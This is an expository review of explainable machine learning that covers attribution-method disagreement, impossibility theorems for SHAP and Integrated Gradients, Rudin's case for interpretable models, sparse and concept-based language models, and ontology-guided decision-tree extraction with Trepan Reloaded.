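Explanation methods often disagree, which is a problem for a bank that tries several and trusts whatever they agree on. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method and 21 had often seen them disagree. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. For images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or single pixels. The rankings from LIME and SHAP, which scored patches, had a correlation of 0.90, while those from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

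Part of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Suppose a loan score is 2 × income + 1 × savings, with both measured from the average, and an applicant has an income of 0.1 and savings of 3. The gradient is 2 for income and 1 for savings, so income ranks first. Integrated Gradients, starting from the average applicant, gives 0.2 for income and 3 for savings, so savings rank first. Both rankings are correct, because income has the larger effect per unit but savings contributed more to this applicant's score. The signs can also differ. If the applicant's savings were below average, Integrated Gradients would give savings a negative value, while the gradient would still be 1.

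The COMPAS results fit this account. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with gradients multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Users often don't make this distinction. In a follow-up study, about 25 researchers and practitioners were asked how they resolve disagreements between methods. In 86% of the answers, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no rule.

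More recent work tries to settle such disputes by measuring faithfulness, but the measures have the same problem. One test deletes the pixels a method ranks highest, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that what replaces them can affect which method the test favours. Another checks whether the scores add up to the change in the output, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods designed to produce such scores pass trivially. *XAI-Units* (2025) concludes that, without known correct answers, most measures allow only a rough comparison of methods.

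### The impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask what happens to a model's output if one feature moves up or down from its present value. A rejected applicant might ask this about income, and an auditor might ask it about a watermark on an X-ray. They prove that a large family of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, cannot guarantee a better answer than guessing.

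The family consists of methods that are complete and linear. A complete method gives scores that add up to the difference between this output and the average output over some comparison data:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

If a model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

The reason for the failure is easiest to see with one feature. Suppose a network uses only income, gives Anna a score of 0.5, and gives the comparison applicants 0.3 on average. Completeness then forces the attribution for income to be 0.2, whether the score rises, falls or stays flat as income increases around Anna's present salary. Linearity extends the argument to networks with many features, since in a model that ignores all features but one, that one must get the same attribution. In general, changing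 what a network does elsewhere can produce any attribution, even if its behaviour near Anna stays fixed.

The formal result concerns any rule for choosing between two hypotheses, such as "rising" and "falling", from the attribution alone:

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the rule's lowest chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is its lowest chance of rejecting that hypothesis when the second is true. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule can improve on that trade-off.

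The proof makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and some comparison data lie outside the range in question. Second, the class of possible models includes models that combine the behaviour in question near the input with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Moderately sized ReLU networks, whose neurons replace negative sums with zero, satisfy the second assumption.

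These are worst-case results, and training might tend to produce networks that avoid the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested the methods on both the applicant's question and the auditor's. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on the three image datasets. The image tests covered individual pixels, so they are weak evidence about the larger regions people usually want to know about.

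The theorems leave several options open. If the model is known to be linear, attributions are enough to recover its behaviour. For sufficiently small changes, the plain gradient gives the right answer. For larger changes, a user can run the network many times with altered inputs. In one example, provided the output couldn't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs could detect over 90% of the networks that reacted to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

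The theorems also don't show that Shapley values are wrong. The figure of 0.2 is a correct measure of how far Anna is above the average, but she can't use it to work out whether a higher salary would help. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that users should decide what question they want answered before choosing a method. Anna's question can be answered directly by changing the salary and running the network again.

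*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar gap for the internal features of a language model. It compared SHAP's scores for 116 sparse-autoencoder features with the effects of steering, which means artificially strengthening or weakening a feature. The scores correlated weakly with the size of the effects (0.26 and 0.28 in the two versions of the test) and did not significantly predict their direction in either version. In the simpler version, where a linear classifier used the features as input, the classifier's own weights predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

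### Training a network to be easier to explain

Linear explanations work badly when a network's output bends sharply around the input. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, proposed to discourage this during training. Their method, ExpO, minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\mathcal{L}(f,x_i,y_i)+\gamma\,\mathcal{R}(f,x_i)\bigr]$$

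where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual prediction error on example $i$. To compute $\mathcal{R}$, ExpO samples points around the example, fits a linear model to the network's outputs there, and takes the average squared error of that fit. A larger $\gamma$ puts more emphasis on being easy to explain.

On most of the datasets they tried, this reduced the local error of LIME's explanations by at least 25%, and often by more than half, with similar or slightly lower prediction error. They also asked 60 online workers to raise a network's predicted house price to a target by changing one feature at a time. They excluded 6 people whose attempts were implausibly long. The remaining 54 needed an average of 8.00 steps with the ExpO network and 11.45 with the ordinary one. When asked which explanations were more useful, 28 chose those for the ExpO network, 11 chose those for the ordinary one and 15 had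 no preference.

This is good evidence that better local explanations can help people with a task, but the explanations improved because the network changed, so a bank can't use ExpO to explain decisions it has already made. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) similarly trains networks so that different explanation methods agree, although methods that agree could still be wrong about the network. ExpO also needs no knowledge of housing or any other domain, so if an ontology-based method improves people's performance, the improvement may not be due to the ontology.

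### Missing terms and relations

The participants in the ExpO study saw labels such as "Item 7" instead of feature names, and could still do the task because they could tell from the scores which button to press. But a loan officer judging whether a refusal was reasonable needs to know what the features mean and how they relate to each other.

Attribution methods explain predictions in terms of a representation that someone chose beforehand. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". LIME scores patches of the image, and no selection of patches can express "sepia-toned". Grouping features helps with part of the problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features cannot represent even some very simple functions of correlated features, whereas scores for groups can. But its method learns the groups from data, so they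 don't come with names.

The units that sparse autoencoders learn often lack names too. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), the naming scheme left more than nine in ten of the sampled features unnamed, so the paper could not compare names between autoencoders trained from different random starting points. Later sections describe attempts to name neurons with an ontology instead.

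A list of feature names and scores would still leave out how the features are related. An explanation might give small scores to "mortgage", "overdraft" and "credit card balance" without indicating that all three are debts. An ontology can state this with three axioms, such as Mortgage ⊑ Debt, and a program could then combine the scores into one statement about debt. A loan officer would find that statement easier to discuss, but the axioms come from the bank, not the network. To find out whether the network treats the three debts alike, someone would have to move an amount from one debt to another and see whether the output changes.

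## The argument for models interpretable by design

A bank that distrusts its post-hoc explanations can look for better ones, or it can replace the network with a model that doesn't need them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued for replacing it. The paper, which a journal published the following year, concerns decisions that can seriously harm people, such as those about bail, medical treatment and credit. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

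1. An explanation that differs from the model must be wrong somewhere.
2. Wrong explanations are dangerous when the stakes are high.
3. People can usually build an interpretable model that is about as accurate as the black box.
4. They should therefore use the interpretable model.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about accuracy. If an interpretable model missed many more tumours than a neural network did, a hospital could reasonably keep the network and accept imperfect explanations.

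### Rules, points and curves

One of Rudin's examples predicts whether the police will arrest a defendant again within two years. A reader goes down the list and stops at the first rule that applies:

- If the defendant is male and aged 18–20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
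- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found this list in data from Broward County, Florida. It searches for the rule list $f$ that minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[f(x_i)\neq y_i]+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)$$

where the first term is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong and the size is the number of rules. With $\lambda=0.01$, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. On the Broward County data, the list has similar true and false positive rates to COMPAS, the proprietary risk score used in US courts, which needs more than 130 factors.

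The list is also easy to criticise, because readers can see that it predicts arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no prior offences, but not for a 19-year-old woman with no prior offences.

A scoring system uses points instead of rules. Another of Rudin's examples gives one point for at least two prior arrests and one for being 18–24 at release, subtracts one for being 40 or older, and has two more lines about prior arrests. A total score of $s$ corresponds to a $1/(1+e^{-(s-1)})$ risk of arrest within three years. A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2, so the risk is 73.1%.

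A generalised additive model, or GAM, replaces the points with curves. For the probability $p$ that a borrower defaults,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_k(x_k)$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve learned from the data for one feature, and $\beta_0$ is a constant. A loan officer can look up an applicant's value on each curve and add the results. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out that the risk of reoffending should fall with age and then level off. A GAM can represent this, whereas a linear model's output has to change by the same amount with every year of age.

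In a plain GAM, one feature's effect can't depend on another. The model can't count self-employment against some applicants and in favour of others, because being self-employed changes every applicant's sum by the same amount. The Explainable Boosting Machine, a widely used kind of GAM, can add terms for selected pairs of features, which a reader can inspect as a coloured grid. These terms don't capture interactions among three or more features, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs lose accuracy on data where complicated interactions dominate.

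### Prototypes for images

A short rule about individual pixels would mean nothing to anyone, so images need a different kind of interpretable model. Birdwatchers explain an identification by pointing to parts of the bird, and Rudin describes a network, built by her colleagues Chen, Li and others, that imitates this. They added a layer to an ordinary image network. During training, the layer selects parts of the training images as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. For a new image, it finds the part most similar to each prototype and calculates a score for each species $c$:

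$$S_c=\sum_j w_{cj}\,s_j$$

Here $s_j$ is the similarity to prototype $j$, and $w_{cj}$ is that prototype's weight for the species. The network outputs the species with the highest score. It computes its answer from these terms, so displaying them is not a post-hoc explanation. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the networks they were built from.

But only the last step is readable. The similarities come from an ordinary deep network, which may rate things as similar that don't look similar to a person. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann et al., 2021) demonstrated this by adding noise too faint to see, which made a prototype of a bird's head match a bird's belly. JPEG compression, which people barely notice, also changed the similarity scores. A person who sees two heads side by side will assume that the network compared their shape or colour, when it may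 have compared something else. The reader can therefore misunderstand the terms of the sum even though the sum itself is faithful.

### Incomplete and false explanations

Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong. If an explanation matched the model completely, it would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation must differ from the model somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell which explanations to trust.

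This argument treats an incomplete explanation as if it were false. Rudin's appendix contains a counterexample, a model that denies a loan if any one of many conditions holds, such as "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". A client who meets that condition would be refused whatever the rest of her record. The bank can tell her so without mentioning the other conditions, and the explanation is incomplete but true. Such explanations are also possible for black boxes, at least in principle. For instance, the approval rule for Craven and Shavlik's unit has no exceptions, though it is much harder to prove that a rule about a large network has none.

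An exact explanation is not always a good replacement for the model. For example, the tree that Monke and colleagues extracted has over seven million nodes.

Rudin's objection is stronger against explanations that claim to cover a whole complicated model in a few lines. A small surrogate tree or linear model will almost always disagree with the network on some inputs, and even when their outputs match, it can give the wrong reason. In Rudin's example, ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with other factors. If so, ProPublica's model is wrong in the same way as the tree that split on postcode. Outsiders can't check because the formula is secret.

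### How much harm a wrong explanation does

The harm from a misleading explanation depends on how people use it. A rejected applicant may spend a year fixing the wrong problem, whereas a developer looking for a fault can test the explanation and discard it.

Rudin's paper also contains an example of the benefits of post-hoc explanation. Zech and colleagues found that their network for reading chest X-rays had picked up on the word "portable", which is printed on some images and indicates the type of machine. Rudin writes that the problem would have been noticed with an interpretable model "or even an explainable model", meaning a black box with post-hoc explanations. An imperfect explanation can therefore prevent harm if someone checks it. The premise is most convincing for explanations that people cannot check.

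Some of the other harms that Rudin describes come from secrecy or length. Judging by its documentation, COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it, but it would still be long. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, independently of each other, a form with 130 entries has a $1-0.99^{130} \approx 73\%$ chance of containing at least one error. The CORELS list needs only three facts, which lowers the chance to 3%.

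People can also see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Anyone reading the CORELS list can see that it leaves out the seriousness of the crime too, and can take it into account separately.

### Why one of the good models may be simple

Rudin gives a mathematical reason to expect accurate interpretable models in many domains. It starts from an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman, who noticed that very different models often fit the same data almost equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a murder. The Rashomon set contains all the models in a class $F$ whose error is close to the best, which *Can we Agree?* (2023) writes as

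$$R=\{f\in F : L(f)\le L(f^*)+\epsilon\}$$

where $L$ is the error on the training data, $f^*$ is the best model and $\epsilon$ is the extra error that the user will tolerate. If this set is large, it probably includes something simple.

When outcomes are uncertain, a simple model can disagree with a complex one and still be nearly as accurate. Suppose a small decision tree and a neural network disagree about 10% of loan applicants, all borderline, and the network is right about 55% of these. The tree makes the opposite prediction, so it is right about the other 45%. Its overall accuracy is therefore lower by only 10% × (0.55 − 0.45), or one percentage point. If the network were always right about the disputed applicants, the tree's accuracy would be ten points lower.

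*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) makes the general argument precise. In the version in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the key assumption is that every complicated model has a simple one within some distance $\delta$ of it. If the Rashomon set is big enough to hold several separate balls of radius $\delta$, with centres at least $2\delta$ apart, then each ball contains a simple model, so the set contains at least as many accurate simple models as there are balls.

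Rudin and colleagues argue that the assumption is often reasonable, since small decision trees can approximate larger ones. They also explain how noise enlarges the share of good models. When outcomes are partly random, measured error varies more from sample to sample, so complicated models overfit more easily. An analyst who notices this overfitting switches to a simpler class of models, in which a larger share perform about equally well.

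This result is conditional, and "simple" in the proof means only that a model belongs to a smaller class, so someone still has to judge whether people can read it. Finding a simple model can also be hard, because problems like the one CORELS solves have too many candidate models to check them all. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests the shortcut of training several different kinds of model. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a simple model is worth looking for.

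The effect also limits what people can learn about the world from an interpretable model. On one set of credit data, Rudin and colleagues scrambled a feature called ExternalRiskEstimate. This raised the loss of boosted trees (a sum of many small decision trees) by 18% and the loss of an additive model by 1%, although the two models were about equally accurate. A bank could therefore give the same applicant different reasons for a refusal depending on which model it used. Each reason would be faithful to its model, but neither would show what causes people to default.

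Rudin sees having many good models as an advantage, because experts can choose the one that agrees best with what they know. One program listed the 1,365 best small trees for the COMPAS data, and *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) presents a more efficient way to compute such sets. Background knowledge could therefore guide the choice of a model with little or no loss of accuracy.

### Measured gaps in accuracy

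The credit data came from FICO, the US credit-scoring company, which organised a competition in 2018 to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues tested several kinds of model on the data, which have 23 features:

| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% |
| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% |
| Support vector machine (nonlinear) | 72.7% |
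| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% |

The additive risk model is interpretable, but its lead means little because each figure has an uncertainty of about two points. A decision tree with seven leaves and a GAM with 11 features also reached about 72%. The tree took 8.1 seconds to compute and the GAM took 3.15 seconds.

FICO's data may be unusually favourable to interpretable models, since the applicants seem to come from a group whose outcomes are especially hard to predict. However, results on other tabular datasets mostly agree with the FICO result. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. *XNNTab* (2025), a neural network designed to be interpretable, matched boosted trees on two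 datasets and fell slightly short on a third. But Obster found a negative correlation between interpretability and predictive performance for bicycle traffic in four cities. Even without a strict trade-off, interpretable models may perform worse on some datasets, so a bank still has to compare models on its own data.

The choice of interpretable model matters too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable Boosting Machines did best overall, especially at predicting numbers. For classification, the other methods' results overlapped too much to give a stable ranking. An algorithm that searches for the best small decision tree produced trees that were much more compact than ordinary ones and almost as accurate, but training took about a hundred times as long. The study did not include black boxes,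 so it doesn't show how much accuracy a user gives up by ruling them out.

Rizzo, Marcuzzo and colleagues (2023), in *Stop overkilling simple tasks with black-box models and use transparent models instead*, graded the ripeness of bananas from 927 photographs of crates. A decision tree that used only the average amounts of red, green and blue was right 97.2% of the time, while the best neural network, a vision transformer, reached 99.7%. Rizzo and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minimal, and the tree beat both the simplest of their three networks (93.5%) and the market's own staff (75.0%). But it made over eight times as many errors as the transformer, even though colour alone is nearly enough for this task, and average colour would be no use for others, such as telling sparrows apart.

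Text shows a similar pattern. Wang and Manning's 2012 linear classifier, which weighted single words and pairs of words, correctly labelled about 91% of a standard collection of film reviews as positive or negative. XLNet, a neural network from 2019, labelled over 96% correctly. Even the linear classifier has too many weights for anyone to read them all, but a person can check the sum for a single review. No simple model writes text well enough to be worth comparing with neural networks.

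By 2025 Rudin was making the claim specifically about noisy problems, such as predicting whether an applicant will repay a loan, where the applicant's record does not determine the outcome. Recognizing a chair in a photograph is not noisy in this sense, because the image determines the correct label. She accepts that enormously complex networks dominate vision and language, but says they have made no progress on many noisy problems. In the 2018 paper she had already singled out tabular data with meaningful features, though she was more optimistic about vision because of the prototype networks.

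Her case is therefore strong for bail and credit, but weaker for medical images. She proposed a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This makes sense even to someone who doubts the premise about accuracy, because it would produce the missing comparisons.

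Interpretable models take more effort to build, but some of that effort can lead to better accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, using records that went back to the nineteenth century. The algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed version of the data. But engineers could understand the simple models, and their comments helped the team correct the data, which improved accuracy more than any change of algorithm.

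### Language models built to be read

Language is the hardest test for the argument, and two recent projects have tried to make language models readable by design. OpenAI researchers described one approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, normally use almost all of their weights. The researchers trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

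They then removed every part that a model didn't need for a simple task, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. In the circuit that remained, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single marks from double. A later step copies the type of the opening mark to the end. The model could still do the task with everything else disabled, and failed when the researchers disabled the circuit. On average, such circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted text equally well.

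A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one with the same ability. The researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while the largest language models have trillions. The method also explains one narrow task at a time, and each circuit takes separate work after training, so it is somewhere between an interpretable model and a post-hoc explanation.

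The other approach adds a layer of concepts near the output. In February 2026, the start-up Guide Labs released a model of this kind called Steerling-8B, which has eight billion parameters. Most of the information it uses to produce each word passes through about 33,000 concepts that were labelled for training and roughly 100,000 more that it learned without labels. Users can see how much each concept contributed to a word, and can strengthen or suppress that concept. Guide Labs says the model performs in the range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. If so, the concept layer reduces capability only slightly at this size.

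That result is far better than sparse weights have achieved, but this kind of interpretability is weaker. As in the prototype network, a person can follow the final sum but not the deep network that computes its terms. Most of the concepts also had no name at first, and some information bypasses the concepts. Even a named concept may carry information that its name doesn't suggest, a problem known as leakage.

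### Reading a model and making a decision

Suppose the bank does find an accurate GAM. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, doubts that this alone would help anyone decide. He thinks good decision support should help people identify their options, foresee and judge the possible outcomes, and weigh the options against each other. An interpretable model that recommends "refuse" lets the loan officer see how it reached that answer, but it doesn't suggest a smaller loan or a guarantor, and the officer has to work out alone what the model implies about either.

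Rizzo and colleagues conclude that even a transparent model needs some explanation suited to its users. Their decision tree for grading bananas by ripeness consists of thresholds for red, green and blue, and a market worker can't do much with a rule like "red is above 0.6". They therefore drew each grade of ripeness as a region in a three-dimensional plot of colours and marked where a given crate fell.

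Miller prefers systems that offer evidence for and against whatever the user is considering, without giving a recommendation. In his example, a doctor examining a skin lesion sees the three most likely of seven diagnoses. If she selects basal cell carcinoma, the system shows that the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support it, while the asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour count against it.

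Rudin could reply that her argument was about whether an explanation is true and whether people can find a model's faults. Miller's objection applies to post-hoc explanations as well, so it gives the bank no reason to keep its network. His proposal also needs a model to supply the evidence, and a GAM is well suited to that because each curve adds to or subtracts from the score for a diagnosis, and the doctor can see every term. With a black box, a post-hoc method would have to estimate the evidence, and the estimate could be wrong.

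Miller's objection shows that accuracy and readability are not enough to make a model useful. His own remedy is still unproven. As he admits, people who ignore recommendations and explanations may also ignore evidence, and weighing evidence will probably take them more effort than accepting an answer.

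## Extracting decision trees with the help of an ontology

A bank can keep its neural network and give its loan officers a decision tree that imitates it. Craven's algorithm Trepan produces such a tree, and Trepan Reloaded adds an ontology meant to make the tree easier to understand. Confalonieri and colleagues tested this on volunteers, who did better with the new trees, though it is less clear that they learned more about the network.

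### How Trepan questions a network

An ordinary tree-learning program finds the test that best separates the training examples by class, divides the examples accordingly, and repeats this in each branch. It soon runs short of data. The Cleveland heart-disease dataset has 303 patients, so after four rounds of even splits each branch would contain about 19. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, get around this by having the trained network label as many new examples as they need. Trepan works as follows:

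1. Run the network on the training examples and replace the recorded outcomes with the network's outputs.
2. Put the root of the tree in a queue of nodes to expand.
3. Take the most promising node from the queue. If fewer than 1,000 examples reach it, invent more that pass all the tests on the way there, and have the network label them.
4. Choose the test that best separates the network's outputs, and create a child node for each result.
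5. Query the network about each child. If almost all the examples there get the same output, make the child a leaf. Otherwise add it to the queue.
6. Stop when the queue is empty or the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 tests in Craven and Shavlik's experiments.

The most promising node is the one where further tests could add the most fidelity:

$$f(n)=\text{reach}(n)\times\bigl(1-\text{fidelity}(n)\bigr)$$

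Reach is the share of examples that arrive at node $n$, and fidelity is how often the tree currently agrees with the network on those examples. Suppose 40% of applicants reach one node, where the tree agrees with the network 90% of the time, and 10% reach another, where it agrees half the time. The first node scores $0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.04$ and the second scores $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$, so Trepan expands the second one first.

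A test can combine several conditions, such as "at least two of: good credit history, steady job, no debt". Trepan builds these tests by starting with the best single condition and trying out additional ones. Combined tests make the tree smaller, but each one is harder to read.

Trepan invents applicants by drawing each feature separately from its distribution in the training data. In the earlier example of a network that used only credit history, postcode was a good substitute because the two were correlated among real applicants. Among invented applicants they are unrelated, so a test on postcode would barely separate the network's decisions, and Trepan would correctly choose credit history. But drawing features separately also produces applicants who could not exist, and the tree may describe how the network treats them.

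Craven and Shavlik compared Trepan with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from data:

| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | Trepan tree's accuracy | Trepan tree's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
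| Votes in the US Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, and the difference was significant on all but the promoter task. They also had fewer tests. For protein-coding DNA, Trepan needed 10 tests with 36 conditions in total, while C4.5 needed 155 tests with one condition each. Craven and Shavlik used tree size as a stand-in for comprehensibility and did not try the trees out on people.

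### Favouring general concepts

Trepan Reloaded changes how the algorithm compares tests. The usual measure is information gain, the amount by which a test on feature $X$ reduces uncertainty about the network's output:

$$IG(X,S)=H(S)-\sum_j\frac{|S_j|}{|S|}H(S_j),\qquad H(S)=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$$

$S$ is the set of examples at a node, $S_j$ contains those with the $j$-th value of $X$, and $p_c$ is the share of examples with output $c$. The entropy $H$ is 0 if all the examples have the same output and 1 if they are split evenly between two outputs.

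Confalonieri and colleagues expected people to understand general concepts more easily than specific ones. They measure a concept's generality by counting its subconcepts, the descriptions in the ontology that are at least as specific. The count includes the concept itself and the empty class, which has no members. A feature's information content is then

$$IC(X)=1-\frac{\log(\text{number of subconcepts of }X)}{\log(\text{number of subconcepts in the whole ontology})}$$

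In their worked example, an excerpt from the loan ontology has 13 subconcepts in total, 12 of them under Entity and 2 under LoanApplicant:

$$IC(\text{Entity})=1-\frac{\log 12}{\log 13}\approx0.03,\qquad IC(\text{LoanApplicant})=1-\frac{\log 2}{\log 13}\approx0.73$$

The paper gives 0.04 for Entity, apparently a rounding error. Trepan Reloaded multiplies each feature's information gain by $1-IC$, so LoanApplicant would keep 27% of its gain and Entity 97%. A test for Entity would still never appear in the tree, because every applicant is an entity and the test could not distinguish between them.

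The weighting matters more for a feature like gender. In the excerpt, Gender has four subconcepts (itself, Male, Female and the empty class) and therefore keeps 54% of its gain, while a class without subclasses keeps 27%. Suppose being married is such a class, and that its gain at the root is 0.30 while gender's is 0.20. The adjusted gains are 0.08 for being married and 0.11 for gender, so the tree will test gender first, although being married is a better guide to the network's output.

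This preference depends on how someone happened to write the ontology. If they had divided marital status into Married, Single and Divorced, marital status would have had five subconcepts and kept more of its gain than gender did. The network and the applicants would be the same, and the word "gender" would be no harder to understand.

The psychological assumption is also doubtful. Confalonieri and colleagues support it with a 1976 paper on natural categories by Eleanor Rosch and others, but that paper is best known for showing that people prefer a middle level of generality. For example, people more readily call something a chair than furniture or a kitchen chair.

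### Testing the trees on people

Confalonieri and colleagues trained one network on the loan data and another on the Cleveland heart-disease data. From each network they extracted a small, a medium and a large tree with Trepan, and three more with Trepan Reloaded, for a total of twelve trees. The small trees had up to 10 tests and the large ones had 21 to 30.

They recruited 63 volunteers among students, friends and acquaintances. Thirty-four saw the loan trees and 29 saw the heart-disease trees, without knowing which trees had been extracted with the help of an ontology. The volunteers were unusually educated. Twenty-eight had a PhD, and 47 said they were familiar with decision trees.

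In the classification task, participants used a tree to decide a case, such as whether the bank would lend to a man with two children and a given income. In the inspection task, they judged statements such as "your level of education affects your eligibility". In the third task, they read about someone who was refused based on the tree and answered whether that person could do anything to change the outcome.

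| Task | Correct with Trepan | Correct with Trepan Reloaded | Time with Trepan | Time with Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 87% | 94% | 43 s | 24 s |
| Inspection | 78% | 90% | 28 s | 21 s |
| Finding an action | 49% | 67% | 117 s | 58 s |

Participants were also more confident with the Trepan Reloaded trees and rated them easier to understand. Their average rating after the classification task was 4.50 out of 5, compared with 4.06 for the Trepan trees. The differences in the table were statistically significant. In the first two tasks, the advantage remained after Confalonieri and colleagues allowed for the slightly simpler structure of the Trepan Reloaded trees.

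These are large improvements, especially in the third task, but they come from a small number of trees. Each network supplied only three pairs, and the statistical analysis allowed for differences between people but not between trees. One confusing Trepan tree could account for part of the effect. The study also had no control in which the features received random weights, so it is hard to tell whether people benefited from general concepts or just from a different selection of features.

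### Right about the tree, wrong about the network

An answer counted as correct if it agreed with the tree, whatever the network would have done. A participant who read a tree perfectly would therefore get full marks even on cases where the tree was wrong about the network. To see how much this matters, one needs the trees' fidelity:

| | Loans | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of Trepan | 92.75% | 89.25% |
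| Fidelity of Trepan Reloaded | 92.64% | 88.17% |
| Accuracy of the network | 85.98% | 94.65% |
| Accuracy of Trepan | 82.43% | 86.02% |
| Accuracy of Trepan Reloaded | 80.87% | 82.80% |
| Accuracy of C4.5 | 80.48% | 81.97% |

The ontology lowered fidelity by 0.11 points for loans and 1.08 points for heart disease. The heart-disease dataset has 303 patients, so a drop of 1.08 points represents at most three of them.

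For predicting the network's output, the easier trees more than make up for this loss. Suppose people's mistakes are unrelated to the trees' mistakes. Someone who reads a Trepan Reloaded loan tree correctly 94% of the time would then match the network in

$$0.94\times0.9264+0.06\times0.0736\approx88\%$$

of cases, where the second term covers the times when a misreading happens to cancel out the tree's error. The figure for an ordinary Trepan tree is 82%. For heart disease, the figures are 84% and 79%.

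The inspection task and the search for an action concern the reasons for the network's decisions, which fidelity doesn't measure. Trepan Reloaded gives zero gain to any feature missing from the ontology. The loan ontology has no concept for credit history or education, so neither can appear in the tree, however much the network relies on them. A participant could correctly say that education made no difference to the tree's decision, even if it affected the network's.

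An applicant can do something about a poor credit history or a lack of education. A tree that leaves out these factors gives people fewer actions to consider, which could make the third task easier and the advice worse. In Confalonieri and colleagues' regression for this task, the ontology was associated with more correct answers specifically in the loan domain, which may be relevant. They did not check whether the actions people suggested would have changed the network's decision.

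The tiny drop in fidelity on the loan data may mean that the network made little use of the features missing from the tree, such as credit history, in which case omitting them did no harm. Alternatively, the tree may use other features, such as gender or income, as proxies for them. It would then give the right output but misstate the reason for some decisions. Running the network on the same applicants with their credit histories changed would help to distinguish these explanations.

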